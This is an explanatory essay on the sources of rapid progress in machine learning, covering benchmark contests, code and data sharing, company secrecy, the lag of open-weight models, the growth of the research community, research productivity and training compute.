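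In the mid-1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began requiring the teams it funded for this research to work on the same task with the same data. The government's standards laboratory, now called NIST, scored their results by a fixed rule. DARPA could then measure the progress it had funded without judging anyone's theory. This arrangement became known as the common task method. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the same basic rule for modern benchmarks, where researchers may do anything they like with the training data but their models are ranked on a separate test set.

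The linguist Mark Liberman has described how participants in the early contests became absorbed in adjusting a model, submitting new answers, checking the score and starting again. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* reports Liberman's finding that error rates in such contests fall by a fixed percentage each year until they near a limit set by the task and the data.

Donoho concluded that machine learning had succeeded in "essentially those fields where CTF [the common task framework] has been applied systematically". This doesn't prove that the contests caused the success, because contests are easiest to organise for tasks that a computer can score, and machine learning tends to do well on such tasks anyway.

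### When one of the three is missing

If all three practices are necessary, fields that lack one of them should progress more slowly. Donoho gives an example of each gap.

The Netflix Prize shared data and scores, but not code. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It published about 100 million ratings and a leaderboard, but teams could keep their programs private. Donoho objects that such a contest shows who is winning but not how, so other teams can't examine the best method or build on it. Sometimes the winner may only have been lucky with arbitrary adjustments.

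Yet teams in the Netflix contest improved quickly. The best team was 8.4% more accurate than Netflix's system after one year, 9.4% after two and 10.1% at the end, in 2009. Ideas spread without the code, partly because Netflix required prize winners to describe their methods and one competitor explained a very effective technique on a blog within months. Some DARPA contests let teams keep their methods secret, but Donoho still credits contests with bringing face and fingerprint recognition up to human level before deep learning. This suggests that open code is helpful but not essential.

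In clinical research, teams may agree on what to predict and even publish their algorithms, but often only a few approved researchers can see the patients' records. Such restrictions exist because anonymous data can sometimes be traced back to individuals. Arvind Narayanan and a colleague showed that they could identify some Netflix customers by comparing the anonymous ratings the company had released for a contest with public film reviews. In 2010, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a lawsuit.

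Exploratory data analysis has no defined task. A researcher who looks through a public dataset for interesting patterns can share everything, but there is no score for the next researcher to beat.

Sharing data, code and scores doesn't guarantee fast progress. Donoho praises CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, for following all three practices rigorously since 1994. Yet in 2016, after more than 20 years of open competition, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins was still only about 40 out of 100. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, using neural networks and far more computing than most academic teams could afford. CASP provided the data and the test that showed AlphaFold worked.

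In Andrew Gelman's blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman gives another example, certified robustness, which is a model's guaranteed resistance to small, deliberate changes in its input. She had seen a graph showing that the best results had hardly improved in seven or eight years, even though researchers had standard benchmarks.

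### Would other methods have done as well?

Donoho also thinks another method could have produced many similar advances if deep learning had not won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and the Transformer had not appeared in 2017. Companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning after 2012, and the same investment might have improved a rival just as much. Donoho cites a 2020 paper by John Zarka and three colleagues, who matched AlexNet's accuracy with a network that is easier to analyse mathematically.

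Peter Rousseeuw, another statistician, titled his reply to Donoho *An Alternate History for Machine Learning?*. The ImageNet contest offers a partial test of how the field would have progressed without deep learning, because its data and scoring stayed the same while the methods changed. The error rate fell from 28.2% for the 2010 winner to 26.2% for the best entry without deep learning in 2012, or 0.04 log points a year. From AlexNet in 2012 to the last winner in 2017, it fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, or 0.40 log points a year. Sharing was similar in both periods, but the error rate fell about ten times as fast with deep learning.

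This isn't a perfectly fair test, since the money and people moved to deep learning after 2012, but AlexNet had its ten-point lead before most of them arrived. Zarka's network is weak evidence that history could have gone differently. It came eight years later, it only had to match a result that other networks had long surpassed, and its inventors describe it as a deep network.

Contests that use data in tables, such as sales records, provide better support for Donoho's view. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, many winners in the 2010s used combinations of decision trees instead of neural networks. Of the 29 winning solutions that Kaggle described on its blog in 2015, 17 used one such program, XGBoost. Open contests can therefore improve more than one kind of method, and they help researchers find the one that suits the task. Recht (2026) says in *Benchmarking Culture* that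 the ImageNet contest is the reason researchers use neural networks today. Without it, they might have taken years longer to switch.

Donoho used to give computing more of the credit. *Ambitious Data Science Can Be Painless* (Monajemi, Murri and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, attributes the rise of deep learning to the huge number of experiments that cheap computing made possible. It estimates that a research group could buy a million hours of processor time for perhaps $10,000 and use it within a few days. The two explanations are compatible, but each is only partial, because researchers use shared results to decide what to try next and cheap computing to try it.

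### How much researchers share

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that report experiments, the share with a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

Most of the conferences introduced checklists during this period to encourage thorough documentation. Coakley and colleagues compared 35 trends before and after the checklists were introduced, and only 15 sped up, about what one would expect by chance. Researchers were already sharing more before the conferences asked them to, which supports Donoho's and Recht's view that sharing is a matter of culture.

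However, the timing doesn't fit Donoho's explanation well. Between 2012 and 2015, when few papers came with code, the winning error on ImageNet fell by more than three quarters. Shared data were already common, though, with 68% of the 2014 papers using open datasets. The most influential papers were also more open than average. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the most-cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, consistently had open code, so a few widely copied programs may matter more than the average rate of code sharing.

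*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the machine learning and computer vision conferences it studied. Some of the missing code may not have been released yet, since the researchers collected their data in January 2026, a month after NeurIPS 2025. But at two of the conferences the decline began in 2023, which delays can't easily explain.

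The rate also depends on what counts as sharing. *Paper2Code* (2025) counts only papers whose abstracts link to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rates in medical research are much lower, according to *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) and *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), which covers a medical imaging conference.

| Source | Papers | What counts | Share |
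|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | Five AI conferences, 2024 | Link to code in the paper | 69% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Five machine learning and vision conferences | Public training or test code | 40–50%, depending on the conference |
| *Paper2Code* | Three machine learning conferences, 2024 | GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* | 3,967 papers on medical prediction models | Code available | 12.2% |
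| *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* | 500 medical imaging papers, 2014–2018 | Code released | 7.2% |

A link to code doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the experiment. Hicsonmez and colleagues found repositories still marked "code coming soon" after a year or more. Others contain a trained model but not the training code, or leave out the tricks that produced the best score. Coakley's team estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% in ten years, but the estimate rests on an earlier study in which researchers tried to reproduce only 22 papers. They succeeded with six of the seven that had open code and data, and with five of the 15 that had only open data. With so few papers, the true success rate for fully open work could be from about 49% to 97%.

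These figures support the title of Lorena Barba's reply to Donoho, *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*. In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, the statistician Gelman (2024) blames incentives more than technology. A professor may supervise many students who each need to present several breakthroughs a year. No laboratory makes real progress that fast, so researchers are under pressure to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details. Gelman supports Donoho's goal but points out that researchers can be completely open and still do bad science.

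### Does released code spread faster?

Donoho's explanation requires researchers to build on shared work as well as post it. For example, the biology program Seurat, which analyses gene activity in single cells, came with data, code and a simple way to apply it to new experiments. Within a few meetings, a colleague of Donoho's went from doubting the program to saying that nobody would take results seriously without it. Donoho had examined several rival programs and thought Seurat won because it was the easiest to reuse, which means that an easy tool can beat a better one.

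Citation counts are broader but weaker evidence. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without, but they do not claim that the code caused the difference. Strong teams may be more likely to release code, and researchers may tidy up their code for release only when they expect a paper to be popular.

Comparing papers that are alike in other respects can reduce this problem. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that Goyal and colleagues did this in 2023 and found about 20% more citations after a team created a GitHub repository. Such comparisons can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how good the idea was. At BRACIS, a Brazilian AI conference, the advantage of open papers was not robust to removing a few extremely popular ones.

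The link with citations may be stronger for data. Medical imaging papers that used public data received 61% more citations a year than those that used only private data, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 28% to 110%. Even if sharing does cause more citations, they do not measure progress directly, because researchers also cite a program when they use it for comparison or criticise it.

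### The websites and tools

Sharing became easier because a few services handle most of it. Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, so other teams can read them immediately. They keep code on GitHub and build models with PyTorch, a free library. Hugging Face hosts datasets and trained models. Most of the code is also in Python, which makes it easier to combine one team's program with another's. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) reports that around 90% of the repositories linked from papers at major 2024 conferences contain Python.

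Some of the services that support open sharing may not last, although Donoho predicted that the move to frictionless reproducibility would be irreversible. Papers with Code, a Meta-owned website that linked papers to their code and tracked the best scores on thousands of benchmarks, shut down in July 2025. Hugging Face has taken over part of its role. arXiv now requires first-time authors to get an endorsement, after a rise in dishonest and AI-generated papers. Code release fell in 2025, though no evidence links the decline to the closure of Papers with Code.

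### Why other fields share less

Juliana Freire asks in the title of her reply to Donoho whether open sharing can "scale beyond machine learning". Donoho thinks it can, and points to contests in chemistry, statistics and the design of optimisation algorithms. Gelman is more cautious, because open data can conflict with privacy, open code can conflict with commercial aims, and contests are narrow. A reader of Gelman's blog adds that companies often hide what the variables in their contest data mean, so competitors get columns named "Var1" to "Var400" and can't use their knowledge of the subject.

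In most engineering fields, sharing also shortens each attempt less than it does in machine learning. For example, researchers published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and others designed vaccine candidates from it within days. Trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval then took most of the rest of the year, which was still exceptionally fast. Similarly, aircraft engineers can download the shape of a wing and compare their drag calculations in an afternoon, but they still have to build and certify the aircraft, whereas a machine learning researcher who downloads a model already has the product.

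### Secrecy at the leading companies

The hardest objection to Donoho's account is that the leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, yet progress has not slowed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's architecture, size, training data or training method. Recht calls the accompanying document a press release formatted like a paper. METR's time horizons have grown faster since then.

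Figures on published papers leave out the work that companies keep secret. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Since 2018, industry papers have mostly been better documented than academic ones. One explanation is that companies now publish mainly what they don't mind giving away. If so, the share of published papers that release code can rise even while companies withhold their most valuable work.

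Donoho noted the secrecy in 2023 but expected it to matter less over time. He thought companies were relying on ever larger models, that costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold as they had in the previous decade, and that an open community would then catch up. By late 2026, the cost of training the best models was still growing quickly and closed models were still ahead, but open-weight models had stayed close behind.

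### How secret methods spread

Employees carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2023 all eight researchers who wrote Google's Transformer paper had left the company. Many leading AI companies are in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

Competitors can also rediscover a method once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities. DeepSeek published a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning, which made the method OpenAI had kept secret available to everyone.

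In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small open-weight model on them for less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original. Distillation can transfer abilities without revealing how the first company achieved them. But it needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers catch up without explaining how the leader moves ahead.

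### How far behind are open-weight models?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) notes that open-weight developers have often matched closed models in less than a year. Later estimates of the lag are shorter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the lag behind companies' best internal work is probably longer.

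A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's horizon is 1.8 times that of a model three months behind and 3.5 times that of a model six and a half months behind. With a leader at 27 hours, the followers would be at about 15 and 8 hours. After another 3.6 months, all three horizons would double, and so would the gaps between them, even though the lags in months stayed the same.

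Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that whether a gap closes can depend on how one measures performance. Let *P*(*C*) be the performance that a developer gets from effective compute *C*, which counts better hardware and algorithms as well as more spending. Suppose two developers start at *C*₀, and that the leader's effective compute grows *b*-fold a year and the follower's *a*-fold, where *b* > *a* > 1. After *t* years the gap in performance is:

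*P*(*b*^*t* · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* · *C*₀)

If *P* has a ceiling, as a benchmark score does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If *P* equals ln *C*, the gap is *t* · (ln *b* − ln *a*), which grows without limit. The dividing line between shrinking and growing gaps is *P* = ln ln *C*, where the gap settles at a constant. Open models may therefore become good enough for one job while falling further behind at another.

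The model assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms and that the leader's only advantage is faster growth in spending. This would be roughly true if every method soon became public. If companies kept important methods secret, the follower's effective compute would grow more slowly, and an open model would take longer to approach the ceiling.

Sharing may also continue inside large AI companies, where researchers can presumably use colleagues' data, code and test results with little effort. Outside benchmarks still provide a common score. If so, Donoho's cycle of copying and improvement needs easy exchange among enough researchers, but not necessarily public access. The companies publish too little about their internal work for outsiders to test this.

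Secrecy could also set companies back in a way that is very hard to see in the trend in performance. Suppose companies waste half of their computing repeating one another's failed experiments. If compute for experiments doubles every 5.2 months, as compute for training frontier models does, this waste would put them only about five months behind. Progress would then continue at the same rate as long as the wasted share stayed the same.

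## Growth of the research community

Researchers can copy and improve one another's work quickly only if enough of them are doing it. About 600 scientists attended the first NeurIPS conference, in Denver in 1987. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, put attendance at the 40th conference at about 35,000. This growth helps explain the pace of machine learning only if the field grew faster than others and the extra researchers added progress instead of repeating one another's work.

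### What the counts measure

Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts of papers, authors and citations. Conferences also publish figures for submissions and attendance.

Estimates of how fast AI research is growing depend on which papers are counted. Stanford HAI takes computer science papers from OpenAlex, an open database, and uses a program to identify the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. By this count, the number of AI papers grew by 6.3% in 2024. Stanford HAI also uses a different database to count AI-related papers in the natural sciences, and that number rose by 26% in 2025, from 63,547 to about 80,150.

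Databases may also count a paper twice, once as a preprint (an early version on a site such as arXiv) and once as a journal article. Stanford HAI's counts of 2024 papers by type of outlet add up to about 264,000, which is 6,000 more than its total, so some papers were probably counted under two types.

Splitting results into several papers also raises the number of papers, but it doesn't seem to explain its long-run growth. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) cites a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Fanelli and Larivière. The study found that scientists put their names on more papers than they used to, but also have more co-authors. Adjusted for co-authorship, output per scientist had not risen in a century. At least until AI could write papers, then, the number of papers grew mainly because there were more scientists.

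Counting authors directly has other problems. Two people can share a name, and a student who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works in the field for thirty years. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) found 2.7 million authors behind 4.9 million computer science publications, and many had joined the field only recently.

Citations take years to accumulate and are a poor guide to who builds the leading models. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 and six of the 100 from 2024, while its share of notable new models grew.

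Submission counts include rejected papers, which may be submitted to other conferences and counted again. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290. Many of the other 16,285 presumably went to another conference next. Totals for a single conference can also differ because some trackers, such as Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, include withdrawn papers.

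### How fast AI research has grown

The best-known figure comes from *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022), which found that the number of papers posted each month in four AI and machine learning categories of arXiv doubled roughly every 23 months. Its dataset has 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020.

A doubling every 23 months is growth of 44% a year (2^(12/23) = 1.44), or 0.36 log points. If output has always grown at that rate, the total number of papers ever written also doubles every 23 months. The share of all papers that are younger than *T* is then:

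share = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*)

Here *D* is the doubling time. When *T* equals *D*, the share is one half, so half of all AI papers would be less than two years old, and about 84% would be less than five years old.

Computer science as a whole grew much more slowly. Using DBLP, a large catalogue of computer science publications, Küll found that the number of papers published each year roughly doubled in the 12 years from 2007 to 2019. Estimates for all of science vary with the data. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) found that publications in the Web of Science database grew by about 3% a year between 1980 and 2012, which doubles output every 24 years. When they counted the older works that those papers cited, they found growth of 8–9% a year since the period between the world wars. They think the first method misses many publications and the second exaggerates growth,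 because researchers cite old work less.

Bornmann and Mutz, working with Haunschild, later used four databases to estimate that the cumulative number of papers had grown by 5.08% a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years. Krenn and colleagues instead measured monthly output. The two measures grow at the same rate when exponential growth is steady, but when growth speeds up or slows down, the cumulative number shows the change later.

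The 23-month doubling time probably overstates how fast the AI community grew, because researchers also became more likely to post preprints. Küll reports that computer science submissions to arXiv rose from under 10,000 in 2011 to 60,000 in 2021. That is at least 0.18 log points a year, while publications in DBLP grew by 0.06. The difference of 0.12 is roughly the effect of more researchers posting preprints. If AI researchers took up preprints at the same pace as other computer scientists, the community's estimated growth rate falls from 0.36 to 0.24 log points a year, a doubling every 2.9 years.

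Attendance at NeurIPS has grown at a similar rate. NeurIPS (2025) lists 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 8,008 in 2017, a doubling every 2.7 years. Growth has since slowed, although online attendance makes the later numbers harder to compare.

| What the source counts | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints (Krenn and colleagues) | To 2020 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| People at NeurIPS (NeurIPS) | 2010–2017 | 29% | 2.7 years |
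| People at NeurIPS (NeurIPS; Sokolov and Kogan) | 2017–2026 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| AI papers in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| Computer science papers (Küll) | 2007–2019 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| All science, cumulative (Bornmann and colleagues) | Since 1952 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| All science, yearly (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1980–2012 | 3% | 24 years |

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. That is a doubling about every eight years, barely faster than computer science as a whole. The count includes older branches of AI, such as logic and knowledge-based systems, that had no comparable growth. For machine learning alone, a doubling time of three or four years is probably more accurate than either eight years or 23 months.

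### The surge in submissions

Conference figures for 2026 appear to show a new boom. NeurIPS has 7,896 main-track papers, 49% more than in 2025. ICML and ICLR, the other two major machine learning conferences, had 6,352 and 5,355 papers. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) mentions a study of 24,661 ICML submissions.

The largest jump is at ICLR. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root, gives 19,797 submissions for the 2026 conference. A social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gives about 60,000 for 2027 and shows a claim that this exceeds all earlier years combined. Neither count is official, but if submissions even roughly tripled in one year, they grew far faster than the number of trained researchers could have.

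AI-written papers are the most likely reason. According to 新浪科技's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, ICLR's chairs warned that AI lets people who know little about a subject produce what looks like a research paper. They also said that newcomers to machine learning far outnumber senior researchers, so there may not be enough qualified reviewers. The conference now limits submissions and generally requires each paper to come with someone who will review at least three others.

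When an editor at the journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for rejection without review, most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work, according to the TMLR blog. NeurIPS asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions (12.7% of the total) to its track for position papers, which argue for a view.

Researchers can also use AI to write without producing many more papers. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25–50% of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, though unevenly across outlets, but submissions to conferences and journals have risen less. AI tools alone may therefore not explain what happened at ICLR. Machine learning also has more newcomers, and a paper at a leading conference can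 help them get a job.

### From effort to progress

The number of papers is mainly a measure of effort. Economists separate effort from results with an idea production equation:

rate of progress = research productivity × effective researchers

The growth rate of performance is α*S*, where *S* is the effective number of researchers and α is the progress each contributes. Economists usually estimate *S* by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A company that spends $1 billion on research when skilled workers earn $200,000 has 5,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money goes on equipment.

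If α, the rate of progress per researcher, stays constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If the rate stays the same despite the doubling, α has halved.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law. Transistor counts rose by a steady 35% a year in log terms, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.7% a year. They also found declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

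Part of the disagreement about this result concerns what counts as steady progress. Bloom's team expects constant research effort to produce constant percentage growth. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that productivity in whole economies has tended to rise by constant amounts instead. Percentage growth would then slow anyway, and blaming researchers would be misleading. This objection is weaker for chips, which did improve by a constant percentage.

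A fuller version of the equation separates two reasons for falling productivity:

rate of progress = *c* · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of performance so far, and *c* is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers get in one another's way, for example by running the same experiment. If β is above 0, each further improvement is harder to find than the last. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers would only double the rate of progress.

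### Is machine learning getting harder to improve?

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, fits an idea production equation to benchmark results and measures of research effort in computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items). Research productivity was falling in all three. The field's rapid progress up to then therefore seems to have depended on adding researchers quickly, not on ideas getting easier to find.

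ImageNet allows a rough check on progress per researcher. The winning error rate fell by 0.45 log points a year between 2012 and 2014 and by 0.36 between 2014 and 2017, while average attendance at NeurIPS rose from about 2,100 in the first period to 4,900 in the second. If the number of people working on image recognition grew in proportion, progress per researcher fell by almost two-thirds in two or three years. That is much faster than the same decline in chip research, but most people at NeurIPS worked on other problems, and near the end of the contest some remaining errors were probably faults in the labels.

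METR's time horizons suggest a different trend. Their logarithmic growth rate had nearly doubled by November 2026, so productivity fell only if the number of effective researchers grew by a larger factor. That may well have happened at the leading companies. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and several thousand two years later, though many of them don't do research.

Computing complicates both calculations. The simple form of the equation attributes every gain to researchers, including gains that came from buying more chips. If a team of constant size gets five times as much computing each year, its productivity can seem to rise even while good ideas become scarcer. AI systems that do research add to the problem because a count of researchers leaves out their work.

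### Can a field have too many papers?

Johan Chu and James Evans argue in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that a very large number of new papers can slow a field's progress. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing how citations were distributed when a subject was small and when it was large.

In large fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. The most-cited 1% of papers in electrical and electronic engineering received 8.6% of the citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining it.

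Chu and Evans suggest that this happens because researchers don't have more time to read as the literature grows. A reader who faces too many new papers relies on well-known ones and judges the rest by how they relate to those. A new idea normally spreads from a few early readers to their colleagues, but if hundreds of others are published in the same month, none may hold people's attention long enough to spread.

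However, the evidence is about which papers get attention, and a field can keep improving its products while citing the same old papers. Fields also tend to grow as they age, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of having used up the early discoveries.

Machine learning meets some of the conditions for crowding. The three major conferences accepted 19,603 papers in 2026, and someone who read 20 of them a week would get through about 5% in a year. Reviewers also struggle. According to Sina's article, the researcher Jiaxin Pei complained that AI reviewers can find a hundred limitations in any paper but can't tell which ones matter.

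Krenn and colleagues built a network of 64,719 concepts, such as "neural network" and "decision tree", linking two concepts when they appeared in the same title or abstract. Over the years, a shrinking share of the concepts accounted for most of the links. This could mean that researchers were concentrating on deep learning, or only that they had begun to use the same words for the same things.

Their programs could also predict which unconnected concepts researchers would combine next. Given one pair that researchers later combined and one that they didn't, the best program ranked the combined pair higher in up to 93% of cases. For pairs that appeared together in at least three later papers, the figure was above 99.5%. Much of the research therefore follows predictable lines, though the test may be easier than these figures suggest. Researchers eventually combine popular concepts with almost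 everything, so a program can score well by favoring popular concepts, without predicting any breakthrough.

Yet new methods have displaced famous ones even since the field became large. Transformers, introduced in 2017, replaced LSTMs in most language research within about three years. Diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, overtook the previous leading method of image generation in the early 2020s. Benchmarks probably help, because a high score can draw attention to a method from unknown inventors. Muon, for example, became known through a public speed contest. But Transformers have dominated for most of a decade, as Chu and Evans would expect.

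### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in a different pattern of citations. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023) covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It uses the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on or together with it:

*CD* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

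For a given paper, *i* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. A value of 1 means the paper has completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means every later paper that cites it also cites them.

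Park's team used citations from the five years after publication to measure how disruptive papers and patents were. Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by about 100% in the physical sciences. Patents also became less disruptive between 1980 and 2010, with the smallest fall, 79%, in computers and communications. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of other papers grew, which lowered the average.

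Critics think much of the decline comes from the data. If a database has no references for a paper, *j* and *k* are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common for old papers. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that the decline largely disappeared when they removed papers with no recorded references. Park's team replied that a decline remains without them. Alexander Petersen and colleagues also objected that modern papers have longer reference lists. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them, which lowers the index even if science hasn't changed.

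Park's team found some evidence that doesn't depend on citations. The words in paper titles became less varied, and verbs about making things, such as "produce" and "form", became less common relative to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". This is consistent with a shift towards smaller advances, though fashions in titles also change.

The index is especially unreliable for machine learning because researchers cite the benchmarks they use. AlexNet's paper cites ImageNet, and so do many of the papers that built on AlexNet. Each of those later papers counts in *j*, as a sign that AlexNet consolidated earlier work, although it changed the direction of computer vision. A low average for machine learning would therefore be weak evidence that its breakthroughs are becoming rarer.

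### Would more researchers speed up an older field?

The fuller idea production equation gives a way to estimate this. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by *n* log points a year. For progress to be steady, the help from extra researchers (λ*n*) must exactly offset the growing difficulty (β times the rate of progress). In the long run:

rate of progress = (λ/β) · *n*

If two fields had the same λ and β, their rates of progress would be proportional to the growth rates of their research communities. The number of AI researchers grows by 0.24 log points a year, compared with 0.05 for science as a whole, so machine learning would progress about five times as fast. Growth in the community could therefore explain Zhu's main estimate that AI prices fall 3.6 times as fast as battery prices, but not the 18-fold gap that Roodman and Bye report.

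But λ/β differs widely between fields. For chips, progress of 0.35 log points a year and growth in researchers of 0.067 log points a year give a ratio of about 5. By one measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, research on soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, or by about 0.075 log points a year. American soybean yields rose by about 1.2% a year, so the ratio is 0.16, less than a thirtieth of the ratio for chips.

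If the number of soybean researchers had grown as fast as the number of AI researchers, the formula predicts that yields would have risen by nearly 4% a year. That would be a large gain for farming but still slow compared with progress in machine learning. The estimate is also probably too high, because there is a limit to how much sunlight a plant can turn into beans, and each new variety has to grow in a field before anyone can measure its yield.

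The American space programme of the 1960s comes closest to a real test of whether adding people speeds up other engineering fields. NASA and its contractors employed under 50,000 people in 1960 and around 400,000 in 1965, a faster rise than the later growth in AI preprints. Engineers put astronauts on the Moon only eight years after the first American went into space, so a sudden increase in people and money can speed up even a field with expensive trials. But rocketry was young, and the programme pursued a single goal with little regard for cost. After the Moon landings the workforce shrank, and the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell little for about four decades.

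No field can recruit this fast for long. Growing at 0.24 log points a year, a field with 100,000 engineers would need 1.1 million after ten years and 12 million after twenty. According to the equation, progress will slow when recruitment does, unless researchers get better tools or machines take over part of the work.

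## Computing power, architecture and data

Recruitment can't keep growing at this pace, but machine learning researchers have also benefited from enormous growth in computing budgets and yearly improvements in architectures and training data. Experts still disagree about which of these three has contributed most to the field's progress.

### Training budgets

Training compute for notable AI models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to about 1.3-million-fold over ten years.

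Part of this growth comes from chips that do more operations per dollar, and part from companies spending more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes an Epoch AI estimate that operations per dollar rise 30% a year. That is 0.26 log points a year, compared with 1.41 for training compute as a whole, so better chips account for a little under a fifth of the growth. At these rates, they multiply training compute by 14 over ten years, and higher spending accounts for most of the remaining factor of 97,000. Epoch AI estimates that for frontier models, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold, which would make the chips' share slightly higher, at 22%.

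Machine learning has benefited from chips that the semiconductor industry improved for other uses. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, and the Toronto team trained AlexNet on two gaming cards. Better chips alone cut the cost of training a given model by 0.26 log points (about 23%) a year, almost twice the rate at which batteries get cheaper. Aircraft designers gain less from the same chips, which speed up their simulations but not construction.

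The growth in spending is harder to sustain. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they aren't training budgets. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in four years by one that costs $150 billion.

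### What more compute buys

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of 3.0, and one that always gives it 1 in 2 has a loss of 0.69.

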